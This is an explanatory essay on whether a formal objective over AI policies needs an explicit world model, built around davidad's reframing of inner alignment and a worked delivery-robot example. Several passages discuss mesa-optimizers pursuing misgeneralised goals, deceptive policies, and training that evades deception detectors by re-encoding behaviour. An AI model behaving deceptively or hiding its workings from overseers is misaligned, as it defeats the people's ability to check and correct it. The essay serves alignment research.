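# Whether a formal objective over policies requires an explicit model of the world

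## The claim and the terms it uses

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions. Whoever trains the program must first choose an objective, which measures how well the program is doing. AI safety researchers ask whether the objective captures what people want, and whether the trained program does well on it, including in situations that never arose in training. Some researchers hope to answer the second question with a mathematical proof instead of a good record in tests. A proof requires exact definitions, so the objective must be stated mathematically, and it is not obvious how much that statement has to contain.

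David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who writes under the name davidad, argued in the LessWrong forum post *Reframing inner alignment* (December 2022) that an objective must contain a formal model of the world if anyone is to prove things about it. His argument is only a few sentences long, and several of its words, especially "model", have more than one meaning in the field.

### Policies, environments and scores

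A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or a probability distribution over actions, for each history or state. The environment in which the policy acts consists of the possible states, the possible actions, a distribution over starting states, and the transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after each action. It does not include a reward. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) separates environment from objective in the same way to compare 17 ways of stating an objective for the same environment.

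For example, a delivery robot at a depot with one parcel can cross a bridge or take a road. On the bridge, it has a 90% chance of a fast delivery and a 10% chance of falling off. The road always leads to a slow delivery. These facts make up the environment, and "always take the bridge" and "always take the road" are two policies in it.

A trajectory is one complete sequence of states and actions. The robot has three of them: bridge and fast delivery, bridge and fall, road and slow delivery. A utility function, U, assigns a real number to each trajectory, and the robot's owner has settled on 10 for the fast delivery, −50 for the fall and 3 for the slow delivery. Policies get their scores from a further function, J, which assigns a real number to each policy. Very often J is the expected utility, the average of U over the trajectories that the policy may produce, weighted by their probabilities:

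J(π) = Σ P(trajectory | π, environment) × U(trajectory)

For the robot this gives

J(bridge) = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4

J(road) = 1 × 3 = 3

A policy may also randomise. If the robot takes the bridge with probability q and the road otherwise, its score is 4q + 3(1 − q), or 3 + q, so the best policy always takes the bridge. The values 10, −50 and 3 in these sums come from the utility function, and the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 come from the environment.

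Expected utility is one choice of J among many. In the most common reinforcement learning set-up, the designer assigns a reward to each transition, and the utility of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less. One of the most general formalisms that Subramani and colleagues compared allows J to be any function from policies to real numbers, so defining J doesn't require trajectories or averages. They considered finitely many states and actions, and policies that depend only on the current state. In davidad's post, J is also a function from policies to real numbers, but the post doesn't place these limits on the policies.

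### From outer and inner alignment to two steps

The usual way of dividing up the problem comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper describes training as a search for a network that scores well on a "base objective", which in reinforcement learning is generally the expected sum of rewards. The resulting network may itself run a search, for instance by predicting the outcomes of several plans and picking the plan whose outcome it rates highest. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimizer and the criterion by which it rates outcomes its mesa-objective. No programmer writes the mesa-objective, which is whatever criterion happened to produce good results in training.

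Outer alignment is the problem of closing the gap between the base objective and what the programmers intended, and inner alignment is the problem of closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may go competently to the red objects.

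Evan Hubinger later restated the pair, and the restated version is where davidad began. On that version outer alignment means finding a reward function such that a model optimising for it would be desirable, and inner alignment means having a training method, and an argument for it, that results in a model which does optimise for it. His own division, which he credited to the researcher John Wentworth, also has two parts:

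1. Reward Specification: find a policy-scoring function J whose optimal and near-optimal policies are desirable.
2. Adequate Policy Learning: find a policy that actually is optimal or near-optimal for J.

Inner alignment is about what goes on inside the trained network, whereas Adequate Policy Learning is only about the network's score. In the maze example, if J covers mazes with blue doors, a policy that runs to red objects scores poorly whether the network behind it plans ahead or follows a bundle of reflexes. The mesa-optimizer matters in this scheme only because it helps explain why the second step is so hard. Training estimates the score from a finite sample of situations, but J also depends on what the policy does in rare states that the sample may never include. A capable policy that goes wrong outside the sample may stay capable, and it can then exploit the difference between sample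 and objective in nearly the worst possible way.

Davidad holds that inner alignment, in Hubinger's sense, is neither necessary nor sufficient for a desirable policy. An uploaded human of robust good character could be safe despite containing all sorts of internal optimisers. A well-meaning policy could still kill everyone by mistakenly destroying the oxygen in the atmosphere.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had already described this kind of approach in an interview as "a two step plan" to first develop an objective that captures what humans want and then build a system that has internalised it. He called that objective "a ranking over systems", which is very nearly what J is. Alex Turner quotes the interview in his essay *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* and argues against the plan, because he thinks that nobody needs an objective good enough to withstand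 direct optimisation and that such an objective is extremely hard to find. davidad agreed with Turner that the plan is only one strategy among others, but still thought it sufficient and perhaps relatively tractable.

Suppose that, for some function J and some margin ε, every policy that scores within ε of the best possible score safely mitigates existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of something comparably final). Suppose also that some training procedure produces a policy that scores within ε of the best with probability greater than p. Then that procedure produces a policy that safely mitigates existential risk with probability greater than p.

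The same ε appears in both suppositions, so raising it makes the second step easier to defend and the first step harder. In the robot example, the best score is 4, and a robot that takes the bridge with probability q falls short of it by 1 − q. With ε at 0.5, training has to produce a robot that takes the bridge more than half the time. With ε at 2, every policy qualifies, including the one that always takes the road. Training then cannot fail, but whoever defends the first step must show that all of these policies are acceptable. If the owner is unhappy with a robot that falls off the bridge on one trip in ten, the fault is in the score of −50 for a fall, which better training will not correct.

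### The three claims

In davidad's view, the best way to be confident that a policy is near-optimal for J is to prove it. He named policy certificates, regret bounds and model checking as ways to get a guarantee, but did not define them.

A certificate is a mathematical object that proves a bound on how a policy performs in a world model, once someone has checked it against that model. The sum that gave J(bridge) = 4 is a very small certificate, which anyone with the transition probabilities can check line by line. Regret is how much less a learner scores than the best policy would while it is still finding out what to do. A robot that makes 20 trips by road before it settles on the bridge has an expected regret of 20, one point for each trip, and a regret bound is a theorem that this total stays under some limit. In model checking, an algorithm decides whether a stated property holds in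 a formal model of a system, for example that a robot which always takes the bridge falls with probability at most 0.1. According to davidad, model checking seemed likely to be particularly feasible computationally.

The passage that follows this list in *Reframing inner alignment* makes three claims:

1. To prove something about the outer objective, one needs that objective to be formally well-defined, as a function from policies to real numbers, and so "it needs to incorporate a well-defined formal world-model".
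2. This requirement leads out of end-to-end model-free reinforcement learning.
3. It does not lead out of deep learning.

The first claim contains two inferences. One goes from provability to a well-defined function on policies, and the other goes from such a function to a model of the world. The robot example illustrates the second inference. The owner's three utilities do not determine J(bridge), so the bridge policy has no score until someone adds the chance of a fall. Whether the same holds for every J is disputed.

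The second claim concerns model-free methods, which learn a policy or a value function from sampled experience without building or using a model of the transitions. A value function gives the expected future reward from each state under a given policy. Under the bridge policy, the depot's value is 4. A model-free robot could try both routes a few thousand times, average the rewards from each, and choose the bridge without estimating how often it falls. "End-to-end" means that the whole path from raw input to action is trained as a single system.

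On the third claim, davidad pointed out that deep neural networks can still approximate the policy and the value function in model-based reinforcement learning, where the learner plans or learns with a model of the transitions. He also allowed a neural network to simulate the world's dynamics, provided that it only predicts and stays separate from the policy and value networks. This use requires what he called ontology identification, which means finding out which parts of the network's internal state correspond to the things people care about. If a network predicts the robot's next state as a list of several thousand numbers, the owner cannot assign −50 to a fall before knowing which lists mean that the robot has fallen.

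### Defining J and computing it

The comments under the post clarify what the first step requires. Erik Jenner asked whether J accounts for what a policy does in very rare or unfamiliar situations. davidad replied that it does, because J evaluates the policy on all trajectories, using either Bayesian weighting or the worst case. J therefore needs no special detector for deception, since a deceptive policy that is bad must do something bad on some trajectory, and J can penalize it for that. He added that if Reward Specification has a hidden hard part beyond saying what is good and bad, it is "realistically defining the environment".

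He then separated defining J from computing it. Reward Specification only requires someone to define J as a unique mathematical function. He expected computing J to be extremely hard, and the problem of finding guaranteed bounds on it in a practicable amount of time belongs to Adequate Policy Learning. Suppose the robot's route has 40 crossings and a delay may or may not occur at each. One policy then has 2^40 possible trajectories, more than a trillion. Its score is an exact number even if nobody adds them up one at a time. A proof does not always need that exact number. Proving that J(bridge) is at least 3.5 is enough to show that the bridge scores higher than the road.

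He guessed that sophisticated model-checking algorithms would compute the bounds, using AI heuristics in a way that lets a bad heuristic slow the algorithms down but not make the answer wrong. Subramani and colleagues later suggested that the formalisms at the top of their ordering, which can express everything the ones below them can, are probably not tractable to optimise in general.

### Three things called a world model

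The model in davidad's first claim is part of the specification. People write down, or at least adopt, a mathematical description of how the environment responds to actions, and J refers to it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) combines such a model with a safety specification, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the safety specification relative to the model. The verifier needs the world model to predict what effects an output of the AI system would have outside the system. The model need not be made by hand. The paper ranks ways of obtaining one by how much safety each would give if it worked. At the bottom there is no world model, and assumptions about the world remain implicit in the training data and in how the system works. The options above that range from a trained black-box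 simulator, through causal models that human experts have fully audited, to models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical law.

A learning algorithm may also use a model, which need not be the one in the specification. Suppose the specification puts the chance of a fall at 10%, but the robot estimates 12% from its own trips. By the robot's model, the bridge is worth 0.88 × 10 + 0.12 × (−50) = 2.8, which is less than 3, so it plans to take the road. Under J, which uses the specification's 10%, the road scores 3 and the bridge scores 4. Some researchers would like to use a single model for both the specification and the learning algorithm. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that refine a predictive model as they interact with their environment and, alongside it, build a symbolic abstraction for use in formal verification.

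Finally, a trained agent may carry information about the environment's dynamics that nobody wrote down as a model, and that researchers would have to recover from its behaviour or internals. The claim in the title of *General agents contain world models* (2025) is about implicit models of this kind. The planning network that Hubinger and colleagues described would have one, since it predicts the outcomes of its plans. They mentioned a real system, TreeQN, that plans by tree search over an internal representation of the environment's states while it computes its value estimates. TreeQN's designers built the search in, but Hubinger and colleagues suggested that a sufficiently expressive network might learn a similar algorithm during ordinary model-free training.

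## Which policy-scoring functions need a model of the world

davidad gets from proofs to world models in a single sentence. Written out, the argument has three premises:

1. Nobody can prove anything about J unless J is a definite function on policies.
2. J scores a policy by its consequences.
3. The consequences depend on the policy and on the transition probabilities of the environment.

If all three premises hold, anyone who defines J must also specify the transition probabilities, because J(π) is undefined without them. davidad states only the first premise and the conclusion.

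The delivery robot shows how much the environment matters. Let p be the chance of a fall on the bridge, and keep the owner's utilities of 10, −50 and 3. Then

J(bridge) = (1 − p) × 10 + p × (−50) = 10 − 60p

J(road) = 3

The bridge is better only if 10 − 60p is more than 3, so p must be below 7/60, or about 11.7%. A robot that takes the bridge with probability q scores 3 + q(7 − 60p). Always taking the bridge is therefore the best policy when p is 10% and the worst when p is 12%, even though the owner's utilities are the same in both cases.

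This also happens with objectives that aren't averages. Suppose the owner only requires that the robot fall on at most 5% of trips, so J is 1 for a policy that meets this limit and 0 for any other. The robot falls with probability pq. If p is 10%, every policy with q up to 0.5 passes, but if p is 20%, only those with q up to 0.25 do. Subramani and colleagues proved that no utility function on trajectories can reproduce such a threshold objective. With p at 10%, "always take the road" and an even mix of the two routes both score 1, while "always take the bridge" scores 0. But the even mix's expected utility is always halfway between those of the two pure policies.

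Computing J requires knowing only some facts about the environment. The owner has to know the chance of a fall and that the road always leads to a slow delivery, but not the colour of the parcel. Someone who only wants to rank the two routes needs to know even less, since the ranking is the same for any p below 7/60.

### From a reward function to a function on policies

In the most common set-up, the objective is a pair (R, γ), where R gives the reward for each transition and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. A policy's score is the expected discounted sum:

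J(π) = E[ Σ γ^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ]

R and γ contain no transition probabilities, but the expectation depends on them because it is taken over the trajectories that π produces in a particular environment. R and γ therefore define a function on policies only once an environment is given. Subramani and colleagues build this into their definitions, under which a formalism is valid only if it gives an ordering of policies for each environment. The robot owner's three numbers also need an environment to produce a ranking. With the same three numbers, the bridge ranks above the road in an environment where p is 10% and below it where p is 12%.

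Fifteen of the 17 formalisms in their comparison score policies using quantities that don't exist without transition probabilities. In linear temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences of events, the objective might be "the robot never falls". J is the probability that this statement is true of the trajectory, which is 0.9 for the bridge and 1 for the road. Some formalisms use the occupancy measure, which is the expected discounted number of times that a policy goes through each transition. Others use the whole distribution over trajectories. The two exceptions are arbitrary rankings of policies, written down directly, and arbitrary functions from policies to real numbers.

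### Arbitrary functions on policies

The last exception matters for davidad's argument because his J is a function from policies to real numbers. Defining an arbitrary J of this type requires a set of policies, and so a list of states and actions, but no transition probabilities. For the robot, J(q) = 3 + q is a definite function, and anyone can prove that it is highest at q = 1. The formula doesn't include the probability of a fall, but the owner derived it by setting that probability, p, to 0.1 in 3 + q(7 − 60p). Without that derivation, nobody would have a reason to want a high value of 3 + q. So the owner needs a world model if the score is to reflect what will actually happen, but not to make J definite.

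In a larger environment, nobody could write down such a J one policy at a time. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 5^20 deterministic policies, or about 9.5 × 10^13, and entering one score every microsecond would take three years. No table could cover the randomised policies, because there are infinitely many. J therefore has to be a rule that calculates a score from a description of the policy. If the score depends on what happens, a table of transition probabilities gives a far shorter rule, with only 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 entries, plus another 2,000 for the reward on each transition.

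An arbitrary J can also separate policies that produce identical trajectories. Subramani and colleagues prove this with a two-state environment. In the starting state, one action stays put and the other leads to the second state, where two further actions are available. Two policies can both stay in the starting state forever and differ only in what they would do in the second state. An arbitrary J can give 1 to one of them and 0 to the other, but any J computed from trajectories must give them the same score.

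davidad wants J to cover what a policy does in situations that training never reaches. Suppose a robot always takes the road, but would drive over the edge if it were ever on the bridge. In the owner's model the robot never reaches the bridge, so its expected utility is 3, the same as that of a harmless robot that always takes the road. To penalise it, the owner must either add to the model a small chance that the robot ends up on the bridge, or score its choices there directly, whether or not it ever gets there.

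Real-valued scores cannot represent every ranking of policies. For example, an owner might want to rank policies by safety first and use speed only to break exact ties. Subramani and colleagues prove that no function from policies to real numbers can reproduce this ranking if safety and speed vary continuously and independently. The policies at each level of safety would have to occupy an interval of scores, and the intervals for different levels could not overlap. Each interval would therefore contain a different rational number, which is impossible because there are uncountably many levels of safety but only countably many rational numbers. An owner who uses a numerical J has to accept some trade-off between safety and speed.

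### Objectives on behaviour alone

Some objectives do not score consequences. Let J be 1 if a policy gives a forbidden action zero probability in every state, and 0 otherwise. With 20 states, 20 look-ups are enough to compute J. If the policy is a neural network with an enormous number of possible inputs, the check may be very hard, but knowing the transition probabilities would not make it easier. J has the same value in every environment with the same states and actions. A ban in linear temporal logic is weaker, because it covers only the actions that occur along a trajectory.

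A designer could also score a policy by its distance from a trusted reference policy, such as the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the reference robot takes the bridge half the time, a robot that takes it with probability q is at distance |q − 0.5|. With more states, J could be the negative of the largest distance in any state, which again requires no transition probabilities.

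A scoring function needs a model of the world if it averages over the states that the policy visits. Suppose a robot's policy differs from a reference policy by 0.2 at the depot and by 0.6 on the bridge. The average difference depends on how much time the robot spends on the bridge. Regularised reinforcement learning, another formalism that Subramani and colleagues compared, uses this kind of average. It subtracts a penalty from the reward at each step, based on the policy's action probabilities in the current state. If the penalty is entropy, a measure of randomness, then "always go left" and "always go right" can tie while every mixture of the two scores less. No utility function on trajectories can express that preference. But the penalty counts only in states that the policy visits, so it cannot distinguish two policies that differ only in a state neither of them reaches.

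Developers fine-tune language models with a similar objective. They take a fixed collection of prompts and a reward model, which is a network that they have trained to predict people's ratings of replies. They then look for a policy with a high value of

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β × E[KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))]

Here x is a prompt, y is a reply that the policy generates, and r is the reward model's score. The KL divergence measures how much the policy's distribution over replies differs from that of the starting model, π_ref, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that difference.

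Suppose a prompt has two possible replies, with rewards of 1 and 0. The starting model chooses each half the time, and β is 0.5. A policy that always gives the better reply gets a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.5 × ln 2, or about 0.35, so it scores about 0.65. The best policy gives the better reply about 88% of the time and scores about 0.72.

The developers know this objective's environment exactly. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the only transition is to append that token to the text. The prompts supply the starting distribution. J is therefore a definite function with a complete world model, but that world consists only of text and excludes what readers do with the replies. If the reward model assigns high scores to harmful medical advice, a policy that gives such advice may score well, and a proof that the policy is near-optimal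 would still be correct. When the language model holds a conversation or runs commands on a computer, some of the text comes from the user or the computer, and J has no defined value until someone specifies how they respond.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to estimate from a network's weights how often the network would behave catastrophically, and then to train it until the estimate is acceptably low. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of its researchers, this plan requires, among other things, a mathematically well-defined function, possibly slow and impractical, that assigns goodness scores to "model outputs (or perhaps states of the world)". A function that scores outputs can use the output alone, as a reward model does, but one that scores states of the world also needs information about which state the output leads to.

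Even when the objective scores outputs, ARC still needs a distribution over inputs. The ARC researcher points out that we can learn how often people ask for homework help or relationship advice only by measuring it. He is content to learn this from samples because nobody has optimised nature to fool its observers, whereas training may have optimised a network's weights to do so. He also wants to distinguish an AI that makes the world good from one that makes the user think the world is good. To make that distinction by scoring outputs, the scorer must know what effects the outputs have.

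The knowledge needed to score a policy may belong to an overseer rather than the agent. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) considers an agent that tries to maximise the score an overseer gives it. If the overseer bases that score on the expected value of a utility function, the overseer works out the consequences of the agent's action, and the agent pursues the resulting score.

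So the premise that J scores consequences is false for some objectives. This weakens davidad's argument less than it might seem to, because his plan also requires every near-optimal policy for J to be desirable. Suppose the robot's owner bans it from the bridge. The owner can prove that the robot obeys the ban without knowing any transition probabilities, but to conclude that the robot will not fall, the owner also has to know that the road has no drop. J then contains no world model, but the argument that a high J is good still depends on one. That model may stay informal, and nobody can check it with the same rigour. Some bans barely need a world model. For example, a rule that a program never prints a stored password is worth having in almost any environment.

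### Whether anyone needs J

A proof about J requires a definite J, almost by definition. People disagree about whether making an AI system safe requires such a proof, or a J at all. Christiano and davidad both present the two-step plan as one strategy among others.

Turner, who rejects the plan, calls its first half "robust grading" in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*. He thinks nobody has found a scoring function that a capable agent could safely optimise for any real-world task, even one as modest as producing diamonds, or duplicating one strawberry and then doing nothing. Because attempts fail for simple goals as well as complicated ones, he suspects that the difficulty comes from robust grading itself, not from the complexity of human values. He adds that humans did not get their values by learning to optimise a robust grading procedure.

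Turner treats a reward function as a tool that shapes a network, much as a chisel shapes a statue without resembling it. Rewards during training strengthen some of the network's computations and weaken others, and they only need to have the right effect on the network in the situations that training produces. Nobody then has to define a score for every possible policy or describe the environment in which the score would apply.

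Part of this criticism doesn't apply to davidad's version of the plan, because Turner is mainly criticizing agents that themselves care about high evaluations. Such an agent would get its plans rated as producing many diamonds without producing any, if it could. Under davidad's plan, the policy has to score well on J but doesn't have to care about J. But a hard search for a high-scoring policy can still find one that exploits a mistake in J, and davidad agreed with Turner that most choices of J would allow this.

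Erik Jenner objected specifically to having to define the environment. In the comments on davidad's post, he wrote that defining it so robustly seemed hopelessly intractable, and that most of his optimism came from cases where nobody has to. He wasn't sure whether he and davidad disagreed mainly about that difficulty or about the chances of doing well with less formal guarantees. If Jenner is right about the difficulty, the premises may all be true but of little practical use. Turner's approach avoids the world model by giving up the theorem, so confidence about situations that never arose in training has to come from understanding how training shapes networks.

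### Behaviour or code

If a policy is a rule that gives an action for each history, two programs that implement the same rule are the same policy, even if their code differs. davidad calls such programs extensionally equivalent. A scoring function J on policies in this sense must give them the same score.

Davidad used the idea to argue against dealing with misaligned networks by inspecting their internals for signs of deception and steering training away from whatever the inspection flags. Training could then produce a network that behaves exactly as a flagged one would but encodes the behaviour in a form the detector misses. In his view, a detector that gives different verdicts on two programs with identical behaviour is certainly not robust. He accepted two uses of internals. One is to speed up a calculation whose result depends only on behaviour, as backpropagation does when it computes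 derivatives. The other is to look for explanations of the behaviour without favouring those that resemble the network's actual encoding.

Jenner replied that an imperfect detector would be enough if it pushed training away from the simplest deceptive policies and the next simplest policy was not deceptive. He found it plausible that programs with the same behaviour are either similar in structure or too complex for training to find.

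Cryptography gives some reason to worry about the worst case. According to the ARC researcher, most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This technique would scramble a program so that no efficient observer could tell whether the result came from that program or from another of the same size and behaviour. If someone hid a network's workings in this way, he argues, inspecting the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC hopes to get around the problem by recording structure as it forms during training. This worst case does not refute Jenner's claim, which was about what ordinary training is likely to find. ARC's plan seems to be of the kind that davidad accepts, since it uses the weights to estimate how often the network would misbehave, which is a fact about behaviour.

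### Environments that react to the policy

So far, each transition has depended on the current state and action. In some environments it also depends on the policy behind the action. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, so they treat the car the same on both, and careful driving presumably does better. But if cars of this type become common and always drive carefully, other drivers learn that they can cut in front of them. Journeys then take much longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears. Choosing at random between the two driving styles measured the effect of careful actions while other drivers were reacting to a mixed policy.

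The name comes from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes it in its usual form. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or both boxes. The opaque box contains the million only if a highly accurate predictor has already predicted that the agent will take just that box.

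In the version by Bell and colleagues, the predictor knows the policy's probabilities, and the amounts are smaller. Let q be the probability that the agent takes one box. The opaque box then contains 10 with probability q and is otherwise empty, and the transparent box adds 5. One box is worth 10q on average and both boxes are worth 10q + 5, so

J(q) = q × 10q + (1 − q) × (10q + 5) = 5 + 5q

For any fixed q, taking both boxes pays 5 more. Yet J rises with q, and the best policy always takes one box.

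Suppose an analyst measures payoffs while the agent's policy is to take one box. Taking one box pays 10, and taking both in an occasional experiment pays 15. If the analyst models payoffs as depending only on the action, they can easily prove that always taking both boxes is optimal and will earn 15. An agent that adopts this policy earns 5. The proof is valid, but the model has the wrong form because payoffs also depend on the policy.

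Common learning algorithms can go wrong in the same way. Many of them estimate the value of each action and come to favour the action with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues proved that if the estimates become accurate and the learner settles on a policy, every action the policy takes must be the best one available given that policy. In Newcomb's problem, only "always take both boxes" meets this condition.

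Some learners never settle on a policy in a problem called Death in Damascus. A traveller chooses between two cities, and Death has already gone to the one where he expects the traveller to be. If survival is worth 10 and the traveller stays in Damascus with probability q, the policy scores J(q) = 20q(1 − q). An even mix scores 5, and always choosing the same city scores 0. In an ordinary environment, at least one of the best policies is deterministic, but here the only best policy is random. A learner that nearly always takes its top-rated action cannot settle on an even mix, so it never settles if it keeps exploring.

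Ordinary transition probabilities are enough if the predictor guesses the action itself with a fixed accuracy and the agent cannot randomise in a way that the predictor fails to foresee. If the predictor is 99% accurate, taking one box leads to the million 99% of the time, and taking both leads to it 1% of the time. Bell and colleagues consider their version more realistic for AI systems, because an AI system can at least act pseudo-randomly, while others may know its action probabilities from the source code.

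Their environments react to action probabilities, so two programs with the same behaviour still get the same score. People may also react to how a program is written. They might trust a program they can read and switch off an unreadable one that would have acted identically. The two programs would then have different consequences, so J would have to be a function on programs instead of behaviour.

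An environment can also react to choices that the agent never has to make. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes environments that simulate the agent. In one of them, the agent receives +1 after each action if it would have acted the same way had all its past rewards been zero, and −1 otherwise. Two agents can act identically on the same history and still receive different rewards, because they would have acted differently on a history that never occurred. This is a clear use for a J that distinguishes policies by what they would do on histories that never occur.

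All of this assumes that one can say where the agent ends and the environment begins. *Embedded Agency* (2019) discusses agents that are part of the world they act in. To treat the world as a function of the agent's action, one has to separate the agent from the rest of the world, but in Newcomb-like problems several parts of the world roughly match the agent. One proposal is to treat exact copies of the agent as fully under its control. A table of transition probabilities for states and actions doesn't specify what else changes when the policy changes, so the delivery robot's owner would have to decide whether the model should change only this robot's program, the programs of all robots of the same make, or also the expectations of everyone who has watched them drive.

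## Alternatives to stating one world model

The owner of the delivery robot may not know the chance of a fall, or may not want the objective to depend on one estimate of it. The owner has four other ways to give every policy a definite score: move the probabilities into the utility function, average over every environment that a computer could simulate, take the worst case within a set of environments, or define J as the score in the actual world. Each requires the owner to specify something else.

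### Moving the probabilities into the utility function

The probability of a trajectory τ has two factors:

P(τ | π) = π(τ) × P(τ)

Here π(τ) is the product of the probabilities with which the policy picks the actions in τ, and P(τ) is the product of the environment's starting and transition probabilities. Let Q be any other model that gives positive probability to every trajectory to which P does, and define a new utility function:

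U′(τ) = U(τ) × P(τ) / Q(τ)

Under Q and U′, the policy scores

Σ π(τ) × Q(τ) × U(τ) × P(τ) / Q(τ) = Σ π(τ) × P(τ) × U(τ) = J(π)

The policy affects P(τ | π) and Q(τ | π) through the same factor, π(τ), which cancels in their ratio. The new utility function U′ therefore doesn't depend on the policy, so it preserves every policy's score.

For the robot, let Q put the chance of a fall at 50%. The fast delivery then gets a utility of 10 × 0.9/0.5 = 18 and the fall gets −50 × 0.1/0.5 = −10. The road still leads to a slow delivery worth 3. So

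J(bridge) = 0.5 × 18 + 0.5 × (−10) = 4

The owner could thus adopt a world model without studying the bridge, provided that the utilities are adjusted to compensate. But working out that the utilities should be 18 and −10 requires knowing the 90% and 10% probabilities, so that information has moved from the world model to the utilities. Only the product of probability and utility stays fixed for each outcome, at 9 for the fast delivery and −5 for the fall, and J is the sum of these products.

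The new utilities become extreme in longer tasks. Suppose a route has 40 crossings, each of which causes a delay 10% of the time, but under Q each one independently causes a delay 50% of the time. U′ then multiplies the utility of a trip without delays by 1.8^40, which is about 16 billion. If the original utility was a sum of rewards, one for each transition, the adjusted reward for a transition also depends on all earlier transitions.

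The new pair is less useful than the old one because it preserves expected utilities but not probabilities. Suppose someone used Q to check whether a robot that always takes the bridge falls on at most 20% of trips. They would conclude that it falls more often, although the true figure is 10%. The owner also cannot correct the model later without redoing the utilities. If ice raises the chance of a fall to 20%, the bridge scores 10 − 60 × 0.2 = −2 with the original utilities, and the robot should take the road. With utilities of 18 and −10, the bridge scores 0.8 × 18 − 0.2 × 10 = 12.4, so a robot that updates only its model keeps crossing. It would switch to the road only when the chance of a fall passed 15/28, or about 54%, whereas the owner wanted it to switch at about 11.7%.

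### Deriving probabilities from preferences

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage published a theorem that seems to supply the probabilities without anyone having to state them. In the version given in *Expected Utility in 3D* (Baccelli, 2021), an act is a function that assigns a consequence to each possible state of nature. If a person's preferences among acts satisfy Savage's axioms, then there are a probability distribution over the states and a utility function over the consequences such that the person prefers whichever act has the higher expected utility. The probability distribution is unique, and the utility function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit.

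The robot's owner would then only have to rank acts. Suppose there are two states, a safe bridge and a slippery one, and the usual three consequences. There are 3² = 9 acts, including the impossible one in which the robot falls if the bridge is safe and delivers fast if it is slippery. With 40 crossings that may or may not cause a delay, there are 2^40 states and 3^(2^40) acts. The ranking also reflects the owner's beliefs, including mistaken ones, such as that a slippery bridge is safe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, the derived probabilities and utilities need not be the person's actual beliefs and desires, although they may be the best explanation of the person's preferences.

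The claim that the probabilities are unique assumes that a consequence has the same utility in every state. Without that assumption, the owner's preferences fit both halves of this table equally well:

| | Safe bridge | Slippery bridge | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability (original) | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| Utility of taking the bridge | 10 | −50 | 4 |
| Utility of taking the road | 3 | 3 | 3 |
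| Probability (alternative) | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Utility of taking the bridge | 18 | −10 | 4 |
| Utility of taking the road | 5.4 | 0.6 | 3 |

In the alternative version, the same slow delivery is worth 5.4 if the bridge is safe and 0.6 if it is slippery. Decision theorists call this state-dependent utility. The owner's choices could not rule this version out, because both versions rank every act the same way. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane drew attention to the problem in 1990, and Baccelli traces it back to Jacques Drèze in 1961. Baccelli points out that one could describe everybody who satisfies Savage's axioms as having the same probabilities, such as equal probabilities for all states, and attribute all the differences in their behaviour to their utilities.

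A person's choices don't even reveal which states they consider possible. Someone who thinks that something will never happen makes the same choices as someone who thinks it might happen but doesn't care what they get if it does. Baccelli adds that preferences reveal much more about desires than about beliefs. In both versions of the table, a fast delivery is better than a slow one in each state, a slow delivery is better than a fall, and the second gap is 53/7 times as large as the first.

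davidad accepts that beliefs and desires don't separate uniquely. He uses the point against people who would excuse a lethal policy as well-meaning but incompetent, because he thinks no clean definition of incompetence excludes policies that still kill you. It doesn't damage his argument about world models. His J is the same function under either description, and each description includes a model.

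In the essay *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes about decision theory, considers four accounts of the weights that people put on possible worlds. The weights could be beliefs about which world is real, if only one is, or about which world we are in, if all of them are real. They could also measure how real each world is, or how much we care about it. All four accounts have trouble with the weights we start from before observing anything. These should represent total ignorance, but any particular set of weights contains some information, and it is hard to say where that information came from. Dai leans towards the account based on caring, since people are allowed to have arbitrary values.

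A commenter objected that people could then adopt whatever weights they found most pleasant, such as ones on which everything turns out well. Dai replied that people presumably care about other worlds too. He also asked whether the commenter would put all his money into lottery tickets if persuaded that all possible worlds were real.

If Dai is right, the world model inside J is part of the owner's values, so it makes no sense to call it false. A proof that J(bridge) is 4 would then show that the bridge serves those values. It would no longer show how often to expect a fall, which most people who ask for a safety guarantee want to know.

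The reweighting also fails if the environment reacts to the policy. P(τ) then contains the policy's action probabilities, and so does the ratio P(τ)/Q(τ), so no single U′ works for every policy. In Death in Damascus, the traveller scores 0 by always choosing the same city and 5 by choosing each city with equal probability. In any environment that doesn't react to the policy, the even mix would score halfway between the two pure policies, which is 0 here. So no choice of Q and U′ can reproduce these scores.

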